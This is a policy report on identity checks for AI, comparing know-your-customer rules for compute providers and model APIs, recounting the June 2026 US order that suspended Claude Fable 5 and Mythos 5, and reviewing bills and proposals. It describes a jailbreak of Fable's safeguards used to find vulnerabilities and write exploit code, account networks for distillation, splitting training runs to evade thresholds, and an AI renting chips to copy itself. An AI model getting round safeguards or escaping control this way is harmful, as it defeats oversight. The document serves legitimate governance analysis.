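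That advantage is temporary. An ID check that protected only the abilities of Mythos Preview would have been useful in May, but since GLM-5.3's release it would mostly inconvenience defenders. Companies should test each restricted capability against the best open model every few months, and move it to a lower tier once an ordinary criminal can get the same help elsewhere.

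## Is it better to check users of models or buyers of computing power?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, and someone who wants to build a new model may need thousands. Many developers rent them from a compute provider, a company that sells time on its chips. A government could therefore require compute providers to identify their customers, instead of leaving that to the companies that make the models.

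The two checks target different people. KYC at a compute provider is meant to find a customer who is renting enough chips to train or run a dangerous model. That model may not exist yet, and people outside the customer's company may not know about it. At a model API, the model already exists and its developer has tested it, so the worry is what a user will ask it to do.

Checks on people who rent chips would miss a criminal who wants help with one cyberattack, because that may take less than $100 worth of a model's answers. A foreign military laboratory that trains its own hacking model would never be among Anthropic's customers, so checking users would not catch it.

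### The first detailed scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require KYC for any customer whose computing passes a threshold, measured in operations (the individual calculations that chips perform). They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, one of the leading models of the time, so that the rule would cover only a handful of customers. A provider can work out a customer's total without looking at the customer's data, because it already bills by the hour for each chip.

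The customer would name its directors and beneficial owners and give each owner's nationality, home address, date of birth and ID number. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the chips are for, and look into anyone the customer sublets them to. It would warn the customer at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off access at the threshold if the customer hadn't completed the check.

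Providers would also report certain customers to the government, such as those who are on a sanctions list, have unexplained funding, or want far more computing power than today's leading models need. Requiring every customer to be a real legal entity might stop an AI system from renting chips to copy itself.

Egan and Heim took some warnings from banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Customers then began splitting cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several compute providers. Providers could catch this by sharing information, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

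Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. An exporter can't take back a chip it has sold, but a compute provider can cut off a customer at any time and knows how much computing the customer has used.

### What the US government has done

The American rules began as a measure against hackers. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify and record the identity of foreign customers. Egan and Heim note that the order covered all rented computing infrastructure, no matter how little a customer rented.

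President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports when foreign customers used American cloud services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It also required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Each cloud company would have needed a written customer identification program. Companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, determine which customers and beneficial owners were foreign, and verify the identities of those who were. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duties.

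Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. The 2021 order stayed in force, so the identity checks still had a legal basis, but no final rule appears to have followed.

Export controls had a separate gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers them, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power did not count as an export. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy.

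The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as it controls exports. The House passed it in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval. In June, two House members were still calling remote access a major loophole. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the department about suspected misuse.

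BIS amended its export regulations on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

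In practice, the November rule requires data center operators to do part of KYC for large customers but not for small ones. It does not set up a customer identification program like the one Commerce proposed in 2024, but operators can't comply without knowing who ultimately owns their large customers, and US export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

### The two checkpoints compared

| | Buyers of computing power | Users of a model API |
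|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | A handful at Egan and Heim's original threshold, and more each year if it stays fixed | Everyone with an account, plus the people behind intermediaries |
| Size of the transaction | Often tens of millions of dollars, negotiated with sales staff | Sometimes less than a cent |
| What the provider can see | Type and number of chips, hours of use and how the chips are connected, but usually not the work itself | Prompts and answers, if it runs the model |
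| Ease of splitting activity | Harder, because training works best on one large, connected cluster | Easy, as distillers with thousands of accounts have shown |
| Privacy cost | Low for the public; companies must reveal their owners and plans | High, because it affects many individuals and monitoring can expose their conversations |
| Coverage of open-weight models | Can catch someone training one, but rarely someone running one | None once a user has downloaded the model |
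| Reach abroad | Wide, because American companies own most large data centers and the US controls exports of leading chips | Wherever the developer sells access, but not to foreign rivals' models |

Compute providers know much less than model developers about what their customers are doing. Some sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Even without it, training a model and serving one to the public can look similar from outside. A provider may therefore have to rely on what the customer says it plans to do, supported by clues such as how the customer wants the chips connected.

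A provider that runs a model can examine users' requests, which makes it better at catching misuse but also more intrusive. Ansari notes that checking individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than checking a training run does.

Compute thresholds have a serious weakness, as the table's entry on open-weight models shows. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has more than 1,100 gigabytes of memory, about three times what GLM-5.3 needs to run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the server would perform about 10^23 in a year, a thousandth of the old American reporting threshold. A threshold high enough to pick out large training runs would therefore miss a criminal who rents that server to plan attacks.

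Egan and Heim suggested a tiered system that would partly solve this problem, with a light identity check for all cloud customers and a thorough one for those above the threshold. But a light check on everyone loses the main advantage of compute KYC, which is that it affects few people. It would also have the same problems as checking model users, such as borrowed identities and many honest people failing the check.

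### How many chips does a large training run need?

An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, using 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one achieves 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. A run of 10^26 operations then takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

| Chips | Days for 10^26 operations | Days for 10^25 operations |
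|---|---|---|
| 760 | 3,807 | 381 |
| 10,000 | 289 | 29 |
| 25,000 | 116 | 12 |
| 50,000 | 58 | 6 |

If a chip-hour costs $2, the larger run would cost about $139 million and the smaller one about $14 million. Chips that work with 8-bit numbers could finish in roughly half the time.

A customer who wants 25,000 chips for four months will have to negotiate, so the provider should have time to check who the customer is before training starts. But if the provider waits until the customer's running total reaches 10^26 operations, it won't make that check until the day the training ends.

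A total is also easy to evade. The customer could train on 25,000 chips at one provider for 29 days, save the unfinished model, and continue training it at three more providers in turn. Each provider would see 2.5 × 10^25 operations, too few to trigger even the 50 percent warning. Training at one provider at a time avoids the slow connections that make it hard to train one model in several places at once.

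A limit on the number of chips a customer rents at once would catch this, because 25,000 chips stand out from the first day. The November export rule sets a limit of this kind, at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. The rule also counts linked data centers together, which makes it harder to split an order between sites.

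A Chinese company just below that limit would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and about a year for one of 10^25. It could still fine-tune an existing model or run one for many users. It may also be able to buy chips, because BIS began considering sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case in January 2026.

### Most new Claude models fall below the threshold

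On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure covers later stages of training as well as the first, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

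A rule that applied only above 10^26 would therefore miss most of one leading developer's new models, though it might still cover the strongest. A commenter in the same discussion points out that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having exceeded that threshold.

The disclosure weakens the case for compute KYC less than the case for rules about finished models. Kaplan counted the operations used to train each model, while a compute provider counts everything the customer rents, including failed experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as training it. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations might therefore use 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 in total, and cross the threshold if it did all the work with one provider.

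But a given ability requires less and less computing power. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) says Kaplan attributes the low figures to fast progress in algorithms. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

Developers can also skip initial training, the most expensive stage, by starting with an open-weight model. A group that downloaded one and trained it further on hacking would pay only for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks. Kaplan illustrates how much this stage can add with three versions of Claude Sonnet, which predicted text almost equally well after initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

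Capability can increase after training too, because a model often does better when it has more time to reason or can make several attempts. Ansari writes that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the user applies more computing power to each answer. The US and EU thresholds that Ansari reviews do not count this extra computing.

The obvious response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for rules on large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs"). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

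A lower threshold would capture many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators would have to handle large numbers of models or keep raising their thresholds. Regulators therefore have reason to lower the threshold as algorithms improve and to raise it as large training runs become more common.

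Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the computing threshold to keep it current. The panel would use broad tests to see when models had reached a given level of ability with less computing than before. Their goal is for governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs worldwide, which is much more ambitious than KYC.

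Testing three hundred models for dangerous abilities would be a lot of work for a regulator, but companies could easily establish who owns each customer spending $14 million. Compute KYC can and should therefore use a much lower threshold than rules that require safety testing.

### Cloud companies that rent chips and resell models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also sell access to models. A customer could use Claude through one company's platform and rent servers from the same company to run an open-weight model. The company is then both a compute provider and an intermediary, and it could use the same evidence of identity for both services.

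Sharing findings between cloud companies and model developers would be most useful for establishing who owns a customer. Suppose a startup in Singapore has a parent company in Shenzhen. If the startup rents more than about 760 H200s, the cloud company has to know about the parent to comply with the export rule. Anthropic wants the same information, because it doesn't sell Claude to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. If the cloud company shared its finding with Anthropic, the startup couldn't get around the restriction by giving its Singapore address.

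Cloud companies could also connect activities that look harmless separately. A company that sold a distiller both Claude's answers and the chips to train a model on them could notice the connection, although it would have to look across services it normally keeps apart. Distillers could avoid this by buying the answers from one company and the chips from another.

Customers have good reason to object to this kind of surveillance. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models, so a startup that explains its training plans to one of them may be informing a competitor. An ownership check doesn't require such detail, and a cloud company could bar the staff who build its models from seeing what it learns about customers.

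Combining the checks also makes a stolen account more valuable, because a single approval would give the thief access to both services. Cloud companies would still need to ask for a fresh login, or question a sudden change, before letting a customer rent a large cluster.

Some customers rent chips to run open-weight models for other people. A cloud company may verify these customers thoroughly and still know nothing about their users. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate customers who sublet computing power, but doing this for every request would be slow and intrusive. Ansari observes that customers who train models are usually large and easy to identify, while requests to a model are very numerous and often come from software. Nobody has worked out in detail how to apply the methods of one kind of KYC to the other.

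### The case for using both

Each check covers people the other misses, so a government worried about both secret training runs and lone criminals would leave a gap by choosing only one.

Compute KYC is better for the public because it puts most of the burden on a small number of companies with lawyers and sales contracts, and doesn't ask ordinary people for their passports. Its main weakness is coverage. Large developers may own their chips, and Egan and Heim thought that including them would probably require a new law or order. Foreign providers may also refuse to cooperate, and if the US acts alone, customers who care about privacy could move to them. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, which leaves plenty for others to rent.

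Checking model users prevents misuse of closed models better than checking buyers of computing power, because the provider can link a user's identity to their requests. These checks inconvenience many honest people, so they are best reserved for restricted capabilities and suspicious accounts.

Providers can also control finished models without checking users' identities. Ansari rates twenty measures for monitoring models in use, verifying what they do and enforcing limits, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. But Ansari judges none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines. Compute KYC might catch such a state earlier if the state rents the chips through a front company.

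Either check is hardest to apply to someone who rents a single server to run an open-weight model. Requiring a passport for each of these rentals would affect students and small laboratories, and a determined criminal could use a foreign provider instead. Until there is evidence that criminals commonly rent servers for this purpose, compute providers would do better to verify the ownership of customers who rent large clusters, and to investigate small customers only when someone reports an attack from their servers.

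## What happened when access depended on nationality?

In June 2026 the US government made access to two of Anthropic's AI models depend on the user's nationality. Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, then used prompts that got past Fable's safeguards to have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

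After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., Fortune (2026) reports. Older Claude models stayed available.

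Lutnick's letter gave only a brief reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a fuller account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable, and had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined.

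In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if the government recalled any company's model over a single narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop.

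Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and all of them could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the bypass gave a foreign intelligence service nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and Sacks described the bypass as far more dangerous.

Nationality had little to do with the danger, whoever was right about it. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and a foreign spy could have used an American's account. The order probably restricted access by nationality because export law was the quickest tool the Commerce Department had.

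### How the models came back

Six days into the shutdown, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what it would take to lift the order (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

Mythos returned first. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable remained restricted, so for a few days a foreign engineer at an approved company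 could use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, while an American citizen at home could not use Fable.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on July 1.

The settlement covered the bypass and cooperation with the government. According to New York Times reporters Frenkel and Swanson, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

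In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing, quick warnings about serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work.

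Neither account of the settlement mentions checking users' nationality. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* that the detailed commitments are secret and that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the controls back. The letter also gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. He added that AI companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models, S&P Global (2026) reports. Relations with Anthropic improved. In September Lutnick said the administration trusted the company, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

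### Two mistaken reports

Anthropic and Bove both date Fable's return to July 1, and the House members' letter dated June 18 refers to the model's "continued unavailability". Some websites wrongly reported that Fable returned on June 18 with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) retracted the site's earlier version of this story on June 22, but other sites kept repeating it.

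Corsummit (2026) also linked the supposed nationality checks to Anthropic's July ID policy. Anthropic had published that policy on June 8, four days before the order, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar called the policy "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout".

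### How can a company export something without sending it abroad?

If a Texas company shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in its own office, US law treats this as if the company had sent the design to India. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines a deemed export as releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States.

US citizens, including naturalized ones, and permanent residents (green-card holders) are not foreign persons, even if they were born abroad or hold a foreign passport. Boston College's *Key Definitions* also excludes refugees and people who have received asylum.

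If someone has ties to several foreign countries, their most recent citizenship or permanent residency normally determines which country counts. In uncertain cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at family, work and financial ties, according to its *Deemed exports*. An Iranian who later became a Canadian citizen would normally count as Canadian. This usually matters because a company may need a license to share a technology with Iranians but not with Canadians. It made no difference under the June order because Anthropic needed a license for every foreign person.

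Lawyers doubted that the rule covers people who only use a model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the rule fits a model's trained parameters best, but Claude's users send prompts and get answers without ever receiving the parameters. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order broke with the bureau's long-standing view that remote access is not an export.

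The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can distill a model from its answers, so giving the laboratory access is almost the same as giving it the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make using a model an export.

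Rozenshtein suggests the government could argue more narrowly that a single answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop something already under export control, such as certain software for cyberattacks. That would be a good reason to block dangerous answers, but a weak one for stopping a Canadian from asking Fable to edit a letter, unless the safeguards are so poor that any user could get the dangerous answers.

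*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the best practical defense of the order, which is that if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and debate the details later. That justifies acting quickly, but it doesn't settle whether the department had the power to act.

### Why an account doesn't reveal nationality

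Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that users were not asked their nationality when they signed up, and that locations are easy to fake. Even a true location would not have established a user's nationality.

| User | Location | Foreign person? | Document that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Paris | No | US passport |
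| Chinese citizen with a green card | Seattle | No | Green card |
| Indian citizen on a work visa | San Francisco | Yes | Passport and visa, if current |
| Syrian refugee | Detroit | No | Proof of refugee status |
| Citizen of both the US and Brazil | São Paulo | No | US passport |

An ordinary ID check would not have sorted these people correctly. All three who live in the United States could pass it with a driver's license, whatever their citizenship. The Chinese citizen in Seattle and the dual citizen in São Paulo might each show a foreign passport, though neither is a foreign person.

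A provider would therefore have to treat everyone as foreign until they proved otherwise. Many Americans don't have a passport and would need other proof of citizenship, such as a birth certificate, which has no photo to compare with a selfie. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and no company could have collected and checked that many documents on a Friday evening.

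### A US citizen abroad

The June 12 order may have restricted access to Fable for Americans abroad as well as for foreign nationals. Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, but the letter also restricted exports by territory. Harvard Law Review quotes its wording on "sending or taking" the model outside the United States, and that part of export law applies regardless of the recipient's nationality. If sending an answer abroad counts as exporting the model, Anthropic also needed a license to serve an American journalist in Paris.

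The journalist would have passed a nationality check but failed a location check unless they used a VPN. Under the stricter reading, Anthropic would have needed both checks and would have had to repeat the location check whenever a customer traveled.

### A foreign engineer at a US firm

The Indian engineer in San Francisco works for an American software company that would pass any business verification. The engineer and their American colleagues use Claude through the company's account, so Anthropic cannot tell who sent each request.

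The employer is better placed to do so, because it had to check that the engineer was allowed to work in the country. But blocking one person's login may not be enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) warns that the restriction could extend to internal tools, coding software and automated agents that send employees' work to a restricted model. The employer would have to find each of these systems and either block the engineer from using it or switch it to an older model. Even then, an American colleague could paste Fable's answers into a shared document where the engineer could read them.

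If the engineer then received a green card, they would no longer be a foreign person. Their name and face would be the same, and their passport might be too, so the employer would have to update its records before giving them access.

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, had developers who were Canadian citizens working from Canada, so it faced both the nationality and territorial restrictions. It sued the government on June 23. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion called the harm to its business "existential". Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

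### An application with unknown users

The hardest case is a company that reaches Fable through a cloud platform, builds a document-drafting tool on it, and sells the tool to law firms. Anthropic may know the cloud platform and perhaps the toolmaker. The toolmaker knows which law firms pay for the tool but may not know which lawyer or assistant is using it.

Applying the order user by user would require each law firm to collect proof of its staff's status. The toolmaker would then have to attach a yes-or-no answer about the user's status to every request, and the cloud platform would have to pass it on to Anthropic. A mistake or a lie at any step could let a foreign user through, and Anthropic would have no passport to check the answer against. But the answer could leave out the lawyer's name, so Anthropic would not need to hold everyone's identity documents.

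Some requests run automatically, without a user present. If the tool summarizes contracts overnight and emails the results to lawyers in four countries, it is unclear whose nationality should count. Checking only the employee who set up the task would miss everyone who reads the summaries.

The June 26 exemption avoided most of these problems by approving whole organizations, including their foreign employees. A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from foreign spies would do better to start with a list of organizations that control their own staff's access. Such a list can work for a hundred companies using a restricted model like Mythos, but it doesn't help the members of the public who used Fable. For them, fixing the safeguards made more sense than checking passports.

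## Which laws and proposals would make checks compulsory?

At the start of December 2026, no US federal law specifically required AI companies to identify the people who use their models, and the main AI bills in Congress wouldn't have required this either. One bill would punish foreigners for evading the checks that companies already run. Another would let the government restrict who may use a dangerous model, which could force a developer to start checking users' identities. The proposals closest to compulsory KYC come from think tanks.

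The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Measures against distillation

In April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, about foreign campaigns to distill American models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), it was addressed to the heads of federal departments and agencies, so it puts no duty on AI companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) lists the administration's commitments, which are to tell companies what it knows about the campaigns, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against the foreigners responsible. The best practices could include ID checks, but companies would be free to ignore them.

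The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* mentions identity verification only in defining an offense. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized use of a closed model to build or improve another one, where the user gets around access controls such as identity checks, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the model's answers.

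Suppose a broker in Hong Kong pays people abroad to pass Claude's ID check, then sells the accounts to a laboratory in Beijing that trains its own model on Claude's answers. The laboratory would be carrying out a model extraction attack. The broker would be a "fraudulent account network provider", the bill's term for a foreign entity that knowingly helps such customers get around a developer's location limits.

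The government would have 180 days to assess who was carrying out these attacks. It would publish a list of the attackers, and a committee would vote on adding attackers and brokers to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. The President could also freeze their assets. The assessment covers brokers only if they are based in a country of concern such as China, have a parent company there, take direction from a company there, or take part in the extraction themselves, so an independent broker in Vietnam might escape. The definition does not cover American resellers at all.

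Under the bill, Anthropic would get the same protection whether or not it checked anyone's passport, because a breach of its terms is enough. The bill therefore gives companies little new reason to verify their customers.

A House committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a follow-up memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In June the sponsor proposed an amendment to attach the bill to a larger measure (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The bill does not appear to have become law.

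AI companies' lawyers worry that sharing customer information with competitors could break antitrust law. According to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would exempt companies that share information in good faith solely to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release of a dangerous model if they gave written notice first. The sponsors' description includes no duty to identify customers.

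### Bills on dangerous models

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would ban state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would not directly cover most companies that deploy other firms' models, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Those companies would include many of the intermediaries that know the users best.

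Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the pair then turned one part of the draft into a bill. Two provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resemble KYC, but they concern the developers themselves and don't require them to find out anything about their customers. Large developers would have to disclose their beneficial owners, including anyone with a stake of at least 5 percent if the company is private. The largest would also have to hire an "independent verification organization".

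The bill's emergency powers could still lead to identity checks. If the Commerce Secretary found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could restrict its use by "particular persons or categories of persons" or through particular channels. Here, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The Secretary might, for instance, limit a model to approved hospitals and utilities, or forbid access through routing services. To comply with the first order, a developer would have to establish who its customers were.

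Developers would have more protection than Anthropic had in June, when an order restricted access to its models by nationality. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These orders would be the government's only means of restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce might argue that an export order like June's had another purpose, such as keeping a model from foreign military intelligence.

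The emergency powers would also not apply to many models, because the bill covers only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability.

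The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded its status in September. Other proposals that year concentrated on developers too:

- Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency.
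- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
- Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.

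A duty of care could encourage identity checks without mentioning them. If a court decided that a careful company would have vetted the people it allowed to write exploits with its model, other companies would start vetting such users to avoid being sued.

### The states and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California came closer to a KYC rule in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have made the operators of large computing clusters identify some customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

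The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It would still let them regulate how companies deploy AI and how people use it, so a state could probably require a reseller to check its customers.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not require them to identify users. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

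A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. Its examples of safeguards include limiting API access to vetted users and filtering prompts and answers. Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that signs can choose other safeguards if they reduce the risk enough. Other safeguards might not do so for a model that can write working exploits and whose filters are easy to bypass, so the code could make vetted access hard to avoid in a few cases.

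| Measure | What it would do about identity checks on model users | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Encourage better defenses, without requiring checks | Issued in April |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Penalize foreigners who evade checks | Approved by a House committee; apparently not law |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | No duty described; would make it easier to share findings | Introduced; apparently not law |
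| Great American AI Act | None described in published summaries | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | No general duty, but emergency orders could make checks necessary | Introduced in July; last recorded in committee |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Not among their main duties | Enacted |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act silent; code suggests vetted access as one option | Act in force; code voluntary |

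### What the think tanks propose

CNAS would go furthest in penalizing companies that don't check. It wants BIS, the export-control bureau, to put foreign routing services on the Entity List if they lack adequate KYC and have been used for distillation. The proposal sets no minimum number of customers or requests. It doesn't define "adequate" or specify which records a service should keep, so a service that wanted to stay off the list would have to guess how much checking was enough.

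Companies on the list can return under new names. CNAS therefore wants BIS to tell American providers to examine more closely any new intermediary that shares staff, servers, payment channels or routing patterns with a listed one. This would be closer to banking KYC than anything in the bills above, because providers would have to check who is behind a customer's registered name.

CNAS acknowledges a legal gap in the plan. BIS doesn't treat answering API requests as supplying a controlled item, so an American company might still be allowed to serve an intermediary on the list. CNAS proposes closing the gap first with emergency sanctions that forbid Americans to provide AI services to named foreign companies, and later with a statute. Such a ban would indirectly create a KYC duty, because providers would have to check whether new customers were fronts for the named companies.

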